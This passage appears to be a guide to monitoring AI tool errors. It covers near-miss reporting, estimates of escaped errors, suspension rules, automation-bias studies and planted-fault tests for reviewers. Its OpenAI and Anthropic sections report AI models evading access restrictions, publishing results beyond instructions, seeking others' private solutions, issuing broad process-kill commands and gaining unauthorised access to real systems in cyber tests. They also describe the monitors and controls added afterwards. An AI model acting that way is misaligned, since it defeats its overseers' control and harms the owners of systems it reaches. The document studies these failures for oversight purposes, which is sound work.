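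The FAA advises against using the reports to determine distributions or trends in general. Nobody verifies most of them, some groups report more readily than others, and some people may file mainly to protect themselves from a penalty. The FAA recommends using the reports to identify hazards that need further analysis.

The number of near-miss reports about an AI tool doesn't show how often the tool is wrong. Reports may double in the month after a training session because staff have learned where to send them, and there may be none because nobody is checking the results. Calculating an error rate requires knowing how many results someone checked, including those with nothing wrong.

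### Channels for AI errors

AI has no close equivalent of ASRS. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for monitoring near misses. In their study of AI agent failures, Wang and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database held 1,505 records on 17 June 2026, and AIAAC, another public repository, held 2,249. At its current rate, ASRS receives that many reports in less than two weeks.

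Both repositories collect publicly reported cases, so an error that an analyst catches at her desk will rarely appear in either. Each also lacks many of the cases in the other. When Wang and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in the title, 20 from one repository and 16 from the other, only six appeared in both.

Other channels are narrower. *FLARE-AI* (2026) lists a form from the research organisation MITRE for reporting attacks on AI systems, and a Mozilla platform that pays people to find security flaws. Neither is meant for errors such as an invented record number in a factory report.

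Official arrangements are also patchy. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 105 records on serious-incident reporting. Only 27 contained a duty or recommendation to report, and the other 78 confirmed that there was none.

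According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to an observable response or correction. If Reynard is right about feedback, this lack of response will discourage people from reporting. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protection for companies that disclose near misses, similar to the FAA's immunity. For now, most staff will have to rely on their company's own log and on the tool's supplier.

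### Estimating the errors nobody caught

Suppose reviewers check 200 results and catch three errors. If they catch 70% of errors, which the company can measure by planting known ones, the three are probably only part of the total:

**Errors that occurred = errors caught ÷ catch rate = 3 ÷ 0.7, or about 4.3**

About 1.3 errors therefore escaped, but this estimate depends heavily on the catch rate. At 50%, three would have escaped, and at 90%, only 0.3.

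The estimate assumes that the reviewers looked at all 200 results, that the three errors were real, and that the company measured the catch rate on similar errors. Even then, because three errors is such a small sample, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 6%.

A single catch rate can also hide which kind of error escapes review most often. Suppose reviewers catch 95% of invented record numbers but only 40% of summaries that misdescribe a real record. If they caught two invented numbers and one misdescription, an estimated 0.1 invented numbers and 1.5 misdescriptions escaped. Nearly all the escaped errors would be misdescriptions, even though most of the errors in the log are invented numbers.

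If reviewers find no errors, dividing by the catch rate gives an estimate of zero, which is too optimistic, so an upper bound is more useful. If 300 fully checked results contain no errors, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of 300 correct results in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of results checked gives a quick approximation of this upper bound.

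This bound assumes that the checks catch every error, that errors occur independently, and that the 300 results are a random sample of the current version's work. If the checks catch only 70% of errors, the bound rises to about 1.4%. Even 1% may be too high, since a company that produces 5,000 results a year could have 50 wrong ones.

### A rule for suspending the tool

Suspending a tool means switching it off for a particular use until it meets stated conditions. The rule below is based on how bad an error could have been and how often such errors occur. The company should write the rule down before anyone has to apply it, and name the person who decides.

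| If the error had escaped | What triggers a decision | Action |
|---|---|---|
| It could have injured someone or caused a loss that nobody can undo | One credible event, even if someone caught it | Suspend that use at once |
| It would have been expensive to repair | Four caught in a block of 200 results | Suspend that use and look for the cause |
| It would have been cheap to correct | Corrections take more time than the tool saves | Change the tool or stop using it for that task |

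A tool that acts outside its permissions belongs in the top row even if it does no damage, because the company no longer knows what the tool might do next.

The figure of four comes from an example in which the company tolerates expensive errors in 1% of results and reviewers catch 70% of them. Reviewers would then catch an average of 1.4 errors in every block of 200 results. They would catch four or more by chance in only about 5% of blocks, but three or more in about 17%. Suspending the tool at three would therefore cause too many false suspensions, so three errors should lead to further checks instead. If the error rate rose to 5%, reviewers would catch at least four in about 92% of blocks.

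The company should count errors found in required checks. If it counted voluntary reports instead, staff who like the tool could keep it running by not reporting.

For severe errors, waiting for a pattern before suspending the tool is too dangerous. Suppose the tool saves two hours per summary, and a wrong decision on a batch does as much harm as losing 40,000 hours. After 1,000 summaries, reviewers have caught one error that would have led to such a decision. If they catch 70% of these errors, an estimated 0.43 have escaped. The expected loss is about 17,000 hours, compared with 2,000 hours saved.

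One event gives only a rough estimate, but the loss would exceed the saving even if the estimate were eight times too high. Waiting for a second event would give a better estimate, but the second error would have a 30% chance of escaping. A severe error may also come from a fault that earlier tests didn't cover, so a good record in those tests is little reassurance.

Suspending the tool has its own risks, because staff must return to a manual process that also produces errors. The company should therefore suspend the narrowest use that contains the fault. The law may limit this choice, as with the EU AI Act's duty to suspend certain high-risk systems.

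### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI paused internal use of a model built to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) gives two examples of the failures behind the decision. In one task, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to an internal channel, but the model got round restrictions on outside access and published them on a public website. In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions.

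OpenAI quickly closed the public posting, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. It is therefore hard to call this a near miss, even though nobody was hurt.

Before restoring access, OpenAI built new tests from the failures and trained the model to keep to its instructions over long runs. It added a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of single actions and can pause the session and alert the user, and it made sessions easier for users to inspect. The company then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low in severity. It restored limited internal access and had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks before the post.

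The replay is useful but limited evidence. OpenAI acknowledges that the model doesn't always repeat the same behaviour, so a replay can go well by luck. The post doesn't give the number of replays, the share of actions caught, or the result OpenAI required for a restart. It also doesn't name who ordered the pause or the restart.

The severity ratings are open to question too. In one miss, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop in one computing environment. The command timed out before it ran. A rating based on what happened would be low, but the rule above is to rate an error by what it could have done.

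### Anthropic's pause

On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards so that testers could measure their abilities, and an outside organisation's test environment mistakenly had internet access. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own tests.

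Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on 31 August, describes the response. The company halted external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly halted internal ones. It also paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks. Like OpenAI, Anthropic doesn't name who made the decisions.

Anthropic restarted each activity under its own conditions. Internal evaluations resumed after it had moved the high-risk ones to stronger isolation and installed software that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. For external evaluations, it asked partners to commit to a set of practices:

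- Close the test environment to the internet by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model look for weaknesses in the environment under close supervision.
- Confirm that the exercise has a solution, because models facing an impossible task often look for other ways to finish it.
- Tell the model which targets and actions are off limits.
- Monitor each run as it happens, and end it if the model goes beyond those limits.

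Most of the training has resumed. Some high-risk tasks remain paused until someone reviews them by hand, and others until updated monitoring software is ready.

Anthropic found the July incidents when it began looking after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, not through routine monitoring. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress, citing Anthropic's own account, wrote in a letter to the company that the earliest incident dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months. One company's disclosure thus helped another find its own failures, whereas the airlines lacked this kind of disclosure in 1974.

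Anthropic had already suspended part of its work in April because of many smaller faults. Its teams were producing training tasks faster than reviewers could vet them, so it froze changes to the tasks for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken instructions or opportunities to cheat, and reinstated each one only after fixing it. Reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed tasks in use longer. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing warnings.

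In a September follow-up, Anthropic said that its pre-release checks had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. It has since added tests based on the incidents, including a misconfigured exercise that has no permitted solution. Each company wrote its own account, and in August Anthropic was still planning an independent review, so outsiders can't yet judge whether the restart conditions were strict enough.

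### Suspending the summary tool

The invented record at the factory falls in the top row of the suspension rule because the summary was about to inform a decision about a batch of medicine. The system owner therefore stops staff from using the tool to propose causes in batch investigations. They can still use it to prepare internal discussions, but are warned to open every record they cite. The owner also asks everyone who has used the tool in a batch investigation to look up the record numbers cited in their summaries, since some of those batches may already have left the factory.

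Before the restart, the supplier has to link every record number to the archive and block any summary that cites a number with no match. The system owner tests this on old summaries, including the one that cited record 2291. The link won't catch misdescribed records, so the tool returns to batch investigations on a trial basis, and a person opens every record it cites. The tool will save little time under this check, but the quality unit can consider a lighter one if the first 300 summaries contain no invented or misdescribed records.

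## Why people carry on, and how to test whether the procedure works

The summary tool's return to batch investigations depends on people opening every record it cites, but a written rule doesn't ensure that they will. Someone may carry on past a stop point because they don't notice the problem, trust the system too much, face a deadline, expect blame for stopping, or have had no response when they stopped before. The evidence is much stronger for some of these causes than for others.

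### Not noticing

People can miss an error even when judging the result is their only task. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) report a controlled experiment in which 86 Python programmers judged whether AI-generated assertions were correct and complete. An assertion states what should be true when a program runs. The programmers judged poorly and were too confident, and plain-language explanations did not help overall.

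*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes an earlier study of 22 professional analysts who checked AI-generated data analyses. The analysts first looked at what the tool had done, and only asked whether the result made sense once something looked off. The factory's stop point for unopened records applies whether or not anything looks off.

### Trusting the system too much

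Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the advice on three of the cases.

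Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct 90.5% of the time with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT.

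The comparison group received good advice rather than none, so part of the gap may come from losing useful help. The trial therefore doesn't show that the doctors did worse than they would have without AI. It also doesn't separate doctors who missed an error from those who had doubts but followed the advice anyway.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy with 72 doctors trained in using AI. They worked with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's overall accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9). The signal gave the doctors a second opinion, so the gain may have come as much from that as from the reminder to be careful.

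Experts doing their own work may be less susceptible to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that didn't find it used experts on tasks that fitted their work. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the rate of switching to wrong AI advice was 9.0% among the general public and 3.9% among cadets at the US military academy West Point. The Pakistani doctors show that experts aren't immune, although their cases were fictitious.

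People are also more likely to carry on when stopping takes more effort. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work or when they viewed AI more favourably. If accepting a result takes one click and stopping takes a seven-field form, many people will accept the result, which is another reason to fill in part of the form automatically.

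Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates what too much trust costs. His model treats checking as a search that takes κ minutes on average to find an error that is there. Someone who believes errors are m times rarer than they are checks too little. Counting the later repairs, the extra loss per task is:

**κ × (m − 1 − ln m) minutes**

With κ = 5 and m = 10, the trusting person finishes about 12 minutes sooner but loses 33.5 minutes overall. Someone who believes errors are ten times more common than they are loses only about seven minutes. The formula applies when errors are common enough that even the trusting person checks something.

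Lijo tested the idea on an AI reviewer, not on people. When he told it that errors in the drafts were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when he gave it the true rate. It also let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none at the true rate.

### Deadlines

Time pressure can make errors worse without making them more frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts worked alone first and, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. Half the images in each round had a time limit. The experts gave up a correct estimate for a wrong AI one at a rate of about 7%, with or without the limit. Under the limit, they relied more on the AI and ended further from the truth. Overall, the AI still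 improved their performance.

In *PaperTrail* (2026), participants had about 20 minutes to answer questions about research papers with AI help. More than half said the time limit made it harder to check claims against the sources. These are self-reports, and the study didn't include a longer session for comparison.

Researchers disagree about how generally time pressure increases reliance on automation. *Offloading Score* (2026) calls the evidence for this effect "robust" and cites seven studies, including one by Rosbach and colleagues. But Rosbach and colleagues call the findings mixed, because people relied on automation less in some time-critical tasks. A company therefore has to test its staff under its own deadlines.

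### Blame and unanswered stops

Most of the evidence on blame concerns physical danger, not AI. *Power and Voice at Work* (NELP and Worker Institute at Cornell, 2021) reports a survey in which 47% of working New Yorkers said possible retaliation could prevent them from refusing unsafe work, compared with 37% in the rest of the United States. These answers are people's predictions of what they would do.

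Someone who escalates an AI-assisted result also has to admit to using AI, which could look bad. An earlier study by Gai and colleagues found that reviewers rated programmers about a third of a standard deviation less competent when they knew AI had helped. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) found no such penalty in code review, in an experiment large enough to detect one of that size. Some participants may have overlooked the AI label, since only 28 of 238 written comments on labelled code mentioned AI. The penalty may still exist in workplaces where using AI is unusual.

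The evidence on how people react when nobody answers a stop is even weaker. *Injury Profiles Associated with Artisanal and Small-Scale Gold Mining in Tarkwa, Ghana* reports a survey in which 371 miners answered questions about their employers. Of these, 26.1% said their employer never acted on their safety concerns, and 12.1% had at some time refused to work because of a danger. Their reasons included machines that stayed broken after several complaints, so being ignored led some miners to stop work. Reynard's experience with aviation reports suggests instead that people give up when nothing happens. Both reactions are plausible, and a miner in danger has a stronger reason to persist than an analyst who doubts a record number.

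### Do workers use the right to stop?

Many industrial employers give every worker stop-work authority. *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (Sallman and Engler, 2022), a United Steelworkers guide, defines it as the right to stop unsafe work until someone has investigated and dealt with the hazard.

People who have the right on paper may not use it. The trade magazine Safety+Health describes a poll of 2,600 workers in 14 countries by the RAD Group, a consulting firm. Nearly all said their workplace had such a policy, but more than 60% said they wouldn't speak up or intervene if they saw something unsafe. By contrast, *Young workers' perceptions about occupational carcinogens* describes a survey in which about 62% of young workers felt comfortable enough to refuse unsafe work. The results may differ because the surveys asked about different actions, and refusing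 one's own task is easier than interrupting a colleague's.

Neither survey counted actual stops, but the Toyota and Ford figures are counts of actual cord pulls. The large gap between the two plants suggests that the response to a call matters more than the formal right to make one.

Formal stops are also only some of the stops workers make. Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, observed how people at a water utility decided to stop and how procedures influenced them. They note that companies usually try to encourage stopping with assertiveness training and written authority to stop, and that an earlier focus-group study found that these miss some of the most common influences on the decision. That study also found that stopping can take several forms. The analyst who writes the batch history while the question about the seal is open has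 stopped one step but kept working, and a log of formal stoppages might not include that stop.

Practitioners have suggested ways to get people to use stop-work procedures more often, though little experimental evidence supports these suggestions. A safety manager quoted by Safety+Health wants policies that let employees stop unsafe work no matter who is doing it, and says employers must actively promote them. At Shell's plant in Norco, Louisiana, the union local and management developed the process together. For AI-assisted results, the first measures to try are a short form, a named recipient and a prompt answer, because they take little effort and also help people who aren't afraid to stop.

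### Escalating to shed responsibility

Fear of blame can also make people stop too often. If a department punishes wrong results but never counts delays, an analyst is safest sending every doubtful result to the duty manager, who then becomes responsible for the decision.

Suppose two analysts each handle 100 similar results, five of them wrong. The first stops on 10 results and catches four errors, while the second stops on 40 and catches all five. The second analyst's 30 extra stops are worthwhile only if missing an error does more than 30 times as much harm as a stop. A low share of justified stops therefore doesn't prove that someone is shedding responsibility, because careful work on a batch of medicine can produce the same figures.

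The reports give better evidence of whether someone is escalating to avoid a decision. Such a person is likely to leave the "what was tried" field empty and to escalate low-stakes, reversible matters as often as dangerous ones. The number of stops may also rise sharply after a manager publicly blames a colleague, even though the tool's error rate hasn't changed. Senders, like recipients, should be accountable for avoidable delays as well as errors. Before answering a low-stakes question, the recipient can also ask what the sender tried, but if the step is irreversible, the recipient should impose the hold before asking.

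### Planting known faults

A planted-fault test shows whether people catch errors and act on them. Drapeau argues that a company should test whether reviewers detect specific failures, because it can't test whether someone "understands AI risk". His examples include the first three faults below and a model that exceeds its intended use. The factory examples are invented.

| Fault | Example | How a careful reader finds it |
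|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | A record number that the company never issued | Tries to open the record |
| Unsupported causal claim | A real record mentions the seal but doesn't name it as the cause | Reads the record |
| Altered fact | A test result of 91% appears as 97% | Compares it with the laboratory record |
| Use beyond the tool's task | A summary ends by recommending release | Knows what the company approved the tool to do |
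| Omission | The summary leaves out an earlier fault on the same mixer | Searches the archive independently |

The last row comes from experience with AI reviewers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all deletions. The Purolea case suggests that people also have trouble noticing omissions.

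Detection also varies with the kind of fault. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.5 caught 80% of the numerical errors planted in astrophysics papers but only 22% of the citation errors. People may miss different kinds of fault than GPT-5.5 does, so the company should report a catch rate for each kind.

Planted faults can also be too easy to spot. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes an audit of 50 contradictions that a language model had inserted into papers. Human raters found that 34% didn't fit coherently with the surrounding sentences. Faults from the company's own near-miss log are more realistic, provided the people taking the test haven't seen them. Small changes of wording also work well. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gives the example of changing "performs comparably to prior methods" to a claim that the method consistently beats them all.

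The factory could run its test on copies of closed investigations, so that no false entry reaches a live batch record. Someone outside the team would keep the list of faults. Staff would know that tests happen but not when, and would work to the usual deadline. The test should include correct results too, including some that look odd, because otherwise someone who stopped on every result would get a perfect score.

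The test should score whether staff notice a fault separately from whether they stop and escalate it. To measure noticing, the tester can ask staff privately after each case whether anything looked wrong. If staff notice 80% of faults but escalate only 75% of those, 60% of faults reach the duty manager. If the manager answers 90% of these in time, the whole procedure works for 54% of faults. More training in spotting errors would not reduce the share of noticed faults that staff fail to escalate, or the share of escalated faults that the manager fails to answer in time.

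The consulting firm BCG suggests planting occasional errors in ordinary work and telling reviewers at once when they miss one. It warns that too many tests use up the time that AI saves and that too few have little effect. BCG gives no data to support this advice. If managers use the test results to punish people, staff have a reason to tell each other where the planted errors are.

### How little a small test proves

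If reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted faults, their estimated catch rate is 80%, but the 95% interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result) runs from about 56% to 94%. They may therefore be missing anywhere from about 6% to 44% of faults.

| Faults caught | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 56% to 94% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 160 of 200 | 80% | 74% to 85% |

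Results for any one kind of fault are even less certain. If seven of the 20 faults are invented references and staff catch all seven, the true catch rate for invented references could still be as low as 59%.

Small tests are also poor at showing improvement. If staff catch 16 of 20 before a training course and 19 of 20 after it, that is only weak evidence that the course worked. With an unchanged catch rate, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in three.

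These calculations assume that each fault is an independent trial. A company learns little about the rest of the department by giving 20 faults to one tired reviewer, or about other faults by giving one fault to 20 people. It can build a useful sample by spreading different faults across staff and pooling several months of tests, as long as the tool stays the same.

### Qualifying a person for one system, version and use

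Drug manufacturers must already ensure that staff have the education, training and experience for their assigned work. Drapeau's proposal would extend this duty to AI by approving reviewers only for a particular system, version and task, using acceptance criteria set in advance. The analyst would need to be reassessed if her role changed or the supplier made a material update.

The trial in Pakistan supports part of this idea, since doctors who had completed a 20-hour course still did worse with flawed advice. A certificate of attendance is therefore weak evidence that someone will catch errors. The trial doesn't show whether qualification would help people catch more errors, and Drapeau, whose firm advises on workforce qualification, gives no trial results or costs.

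The time required depends mostly on how often the tool changes. Suppose 12 reviewers each need to qualify for two uses, and the supplier updates the tool four times a year. A test with 20 faulty and 20 correct results, at six minutes each, takes four hours, and marking it takes another hour, so testing takes 480 hours a year. Writing 20 new faults for each use and version, at half an hour each, adds 80 hours, for a total of 560. If an error wastes 100 hours, the scheme has to prevent about six errors a year to save as much time as it takes.

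A less time-consuming version would use the full test once a year and a quarter-length test after each of the other three updates. With the same 20 new faults shared among the reviewers, it would take about 290 hours. The short test could show that an update had made the whole team less reliable, but not which reviewer had a problem.

Even the full test can easily misjudge one person. With a pass mark of 16 out of 20, a reviewer who catches 70% of faults on average would pass about 24% of the time, and one who catches 80% would fail about 37% of the time. It makes sense to use the first result to decide who needs practice or a second test, and to keep applying categorical stop points to everyone who passes.

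### What to track

Planted faults measure performance on a few occasions. Five figures from ordinary work show what happens between tests.

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Stops per 100 results | All stops, divided by all AI-assisted results, including those nobody questioned |
| Share justified | Stops on results that proved wrong, divided by all stops with a known outcome |
| Time to answer | The median and the slowest tenth, from sending the report to receiving a decision |
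| Overrides | Results that went past a stop point without the required answer |
| Escaped errors | Errors in a random sample of accepted results, found by an auditor who doesn't know who accepted them |

Stopping on a result that turns out to be correct isn't necessarily a mistake, so a target for the share of stops that prove justified would discourage reasonable questions. A target of zero overrides would encourage people to hide overrides.

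Escaped errors are the hardest to count, because somebody has to check work that already looks finished. Some errors also predate AI. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) measures how many citations in the scientific literature matched no known work before language models existed, and treats only the increase since then as a sign of invented references. The factory could do the same with record numbers. If 1% of the numbers in old reports match no record and 3% do now, the tool may account for the extra two percentage points.

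### When the number of stops falls

If stops fall from 10 to 5 per 100 results over a year, the tool may have improved, the people checking results may be tired, or staff may have learned that stopping gets them into trouble. The table shows invented figures per 1,000 results for each explanation.

| | Last year | Better tool | Tired reviewers | Discouraged staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong results | 50 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
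| Stops | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Justified stops | 40 (40%) | 16 (32%) | 20 (40%) | 20 (40%) |
| Escaped errors | 10 | 4 | 30 | 30 |
| Planted faults noticed | 80% | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Planted faults escalated | 80% | 80% | 40% | 40% |

The share of justified stops is misleading here. It looks worst when the tool has improved, because fewer errors remain to find.

Counting the errors in accepted results can show whether the tool has improved or people are missing errors or passing over them. An audit of 200 accepted results would find about one error if the tool had improved and about six in either of the other cases. Three or more errors would be a good threshold for raising an alarm. If the auditor catches every error, the audit would have about a 5% chance of reaching that threshold if the tool had improved and about a 95% chance in the other two cases.

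Planting faults then distinguishes tired reviewers, who don't notice them, from discouraged staff, who notice them but say nothing. Tired reviewers need less work or more time, while discouraged staff need faster answers and protection from blame. A rise in overrides or in time to answer would be evidence that staff are discouraged.

BCG recommends another comparison, between a system's error rate in tests and the share of its output that reviewers reject. If tests showed that the system is wrong 20% of the time and reviewers reject only 5% of its output, either the reviewers are missing errors or the system now performs differently. This comparison is easy to make because it needs no audit, but it doesn't show which of the two has happened.

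A more accurate tool may also save checking time without reducing the number of errors that escape. In Lijo's model, a well-informed person keeps checking until the remaining risk no longer justifies another minute. That point depends on how much harm an error would do and how fast the person can check, not on the tool's accuracy, so the number of escaped errors stays the same until the tool is good enough to need no checking. Fewer stops with a flat rate of escaped errors are therefore no cause for alarm if staff still catch and escalate planted faults as often as before.
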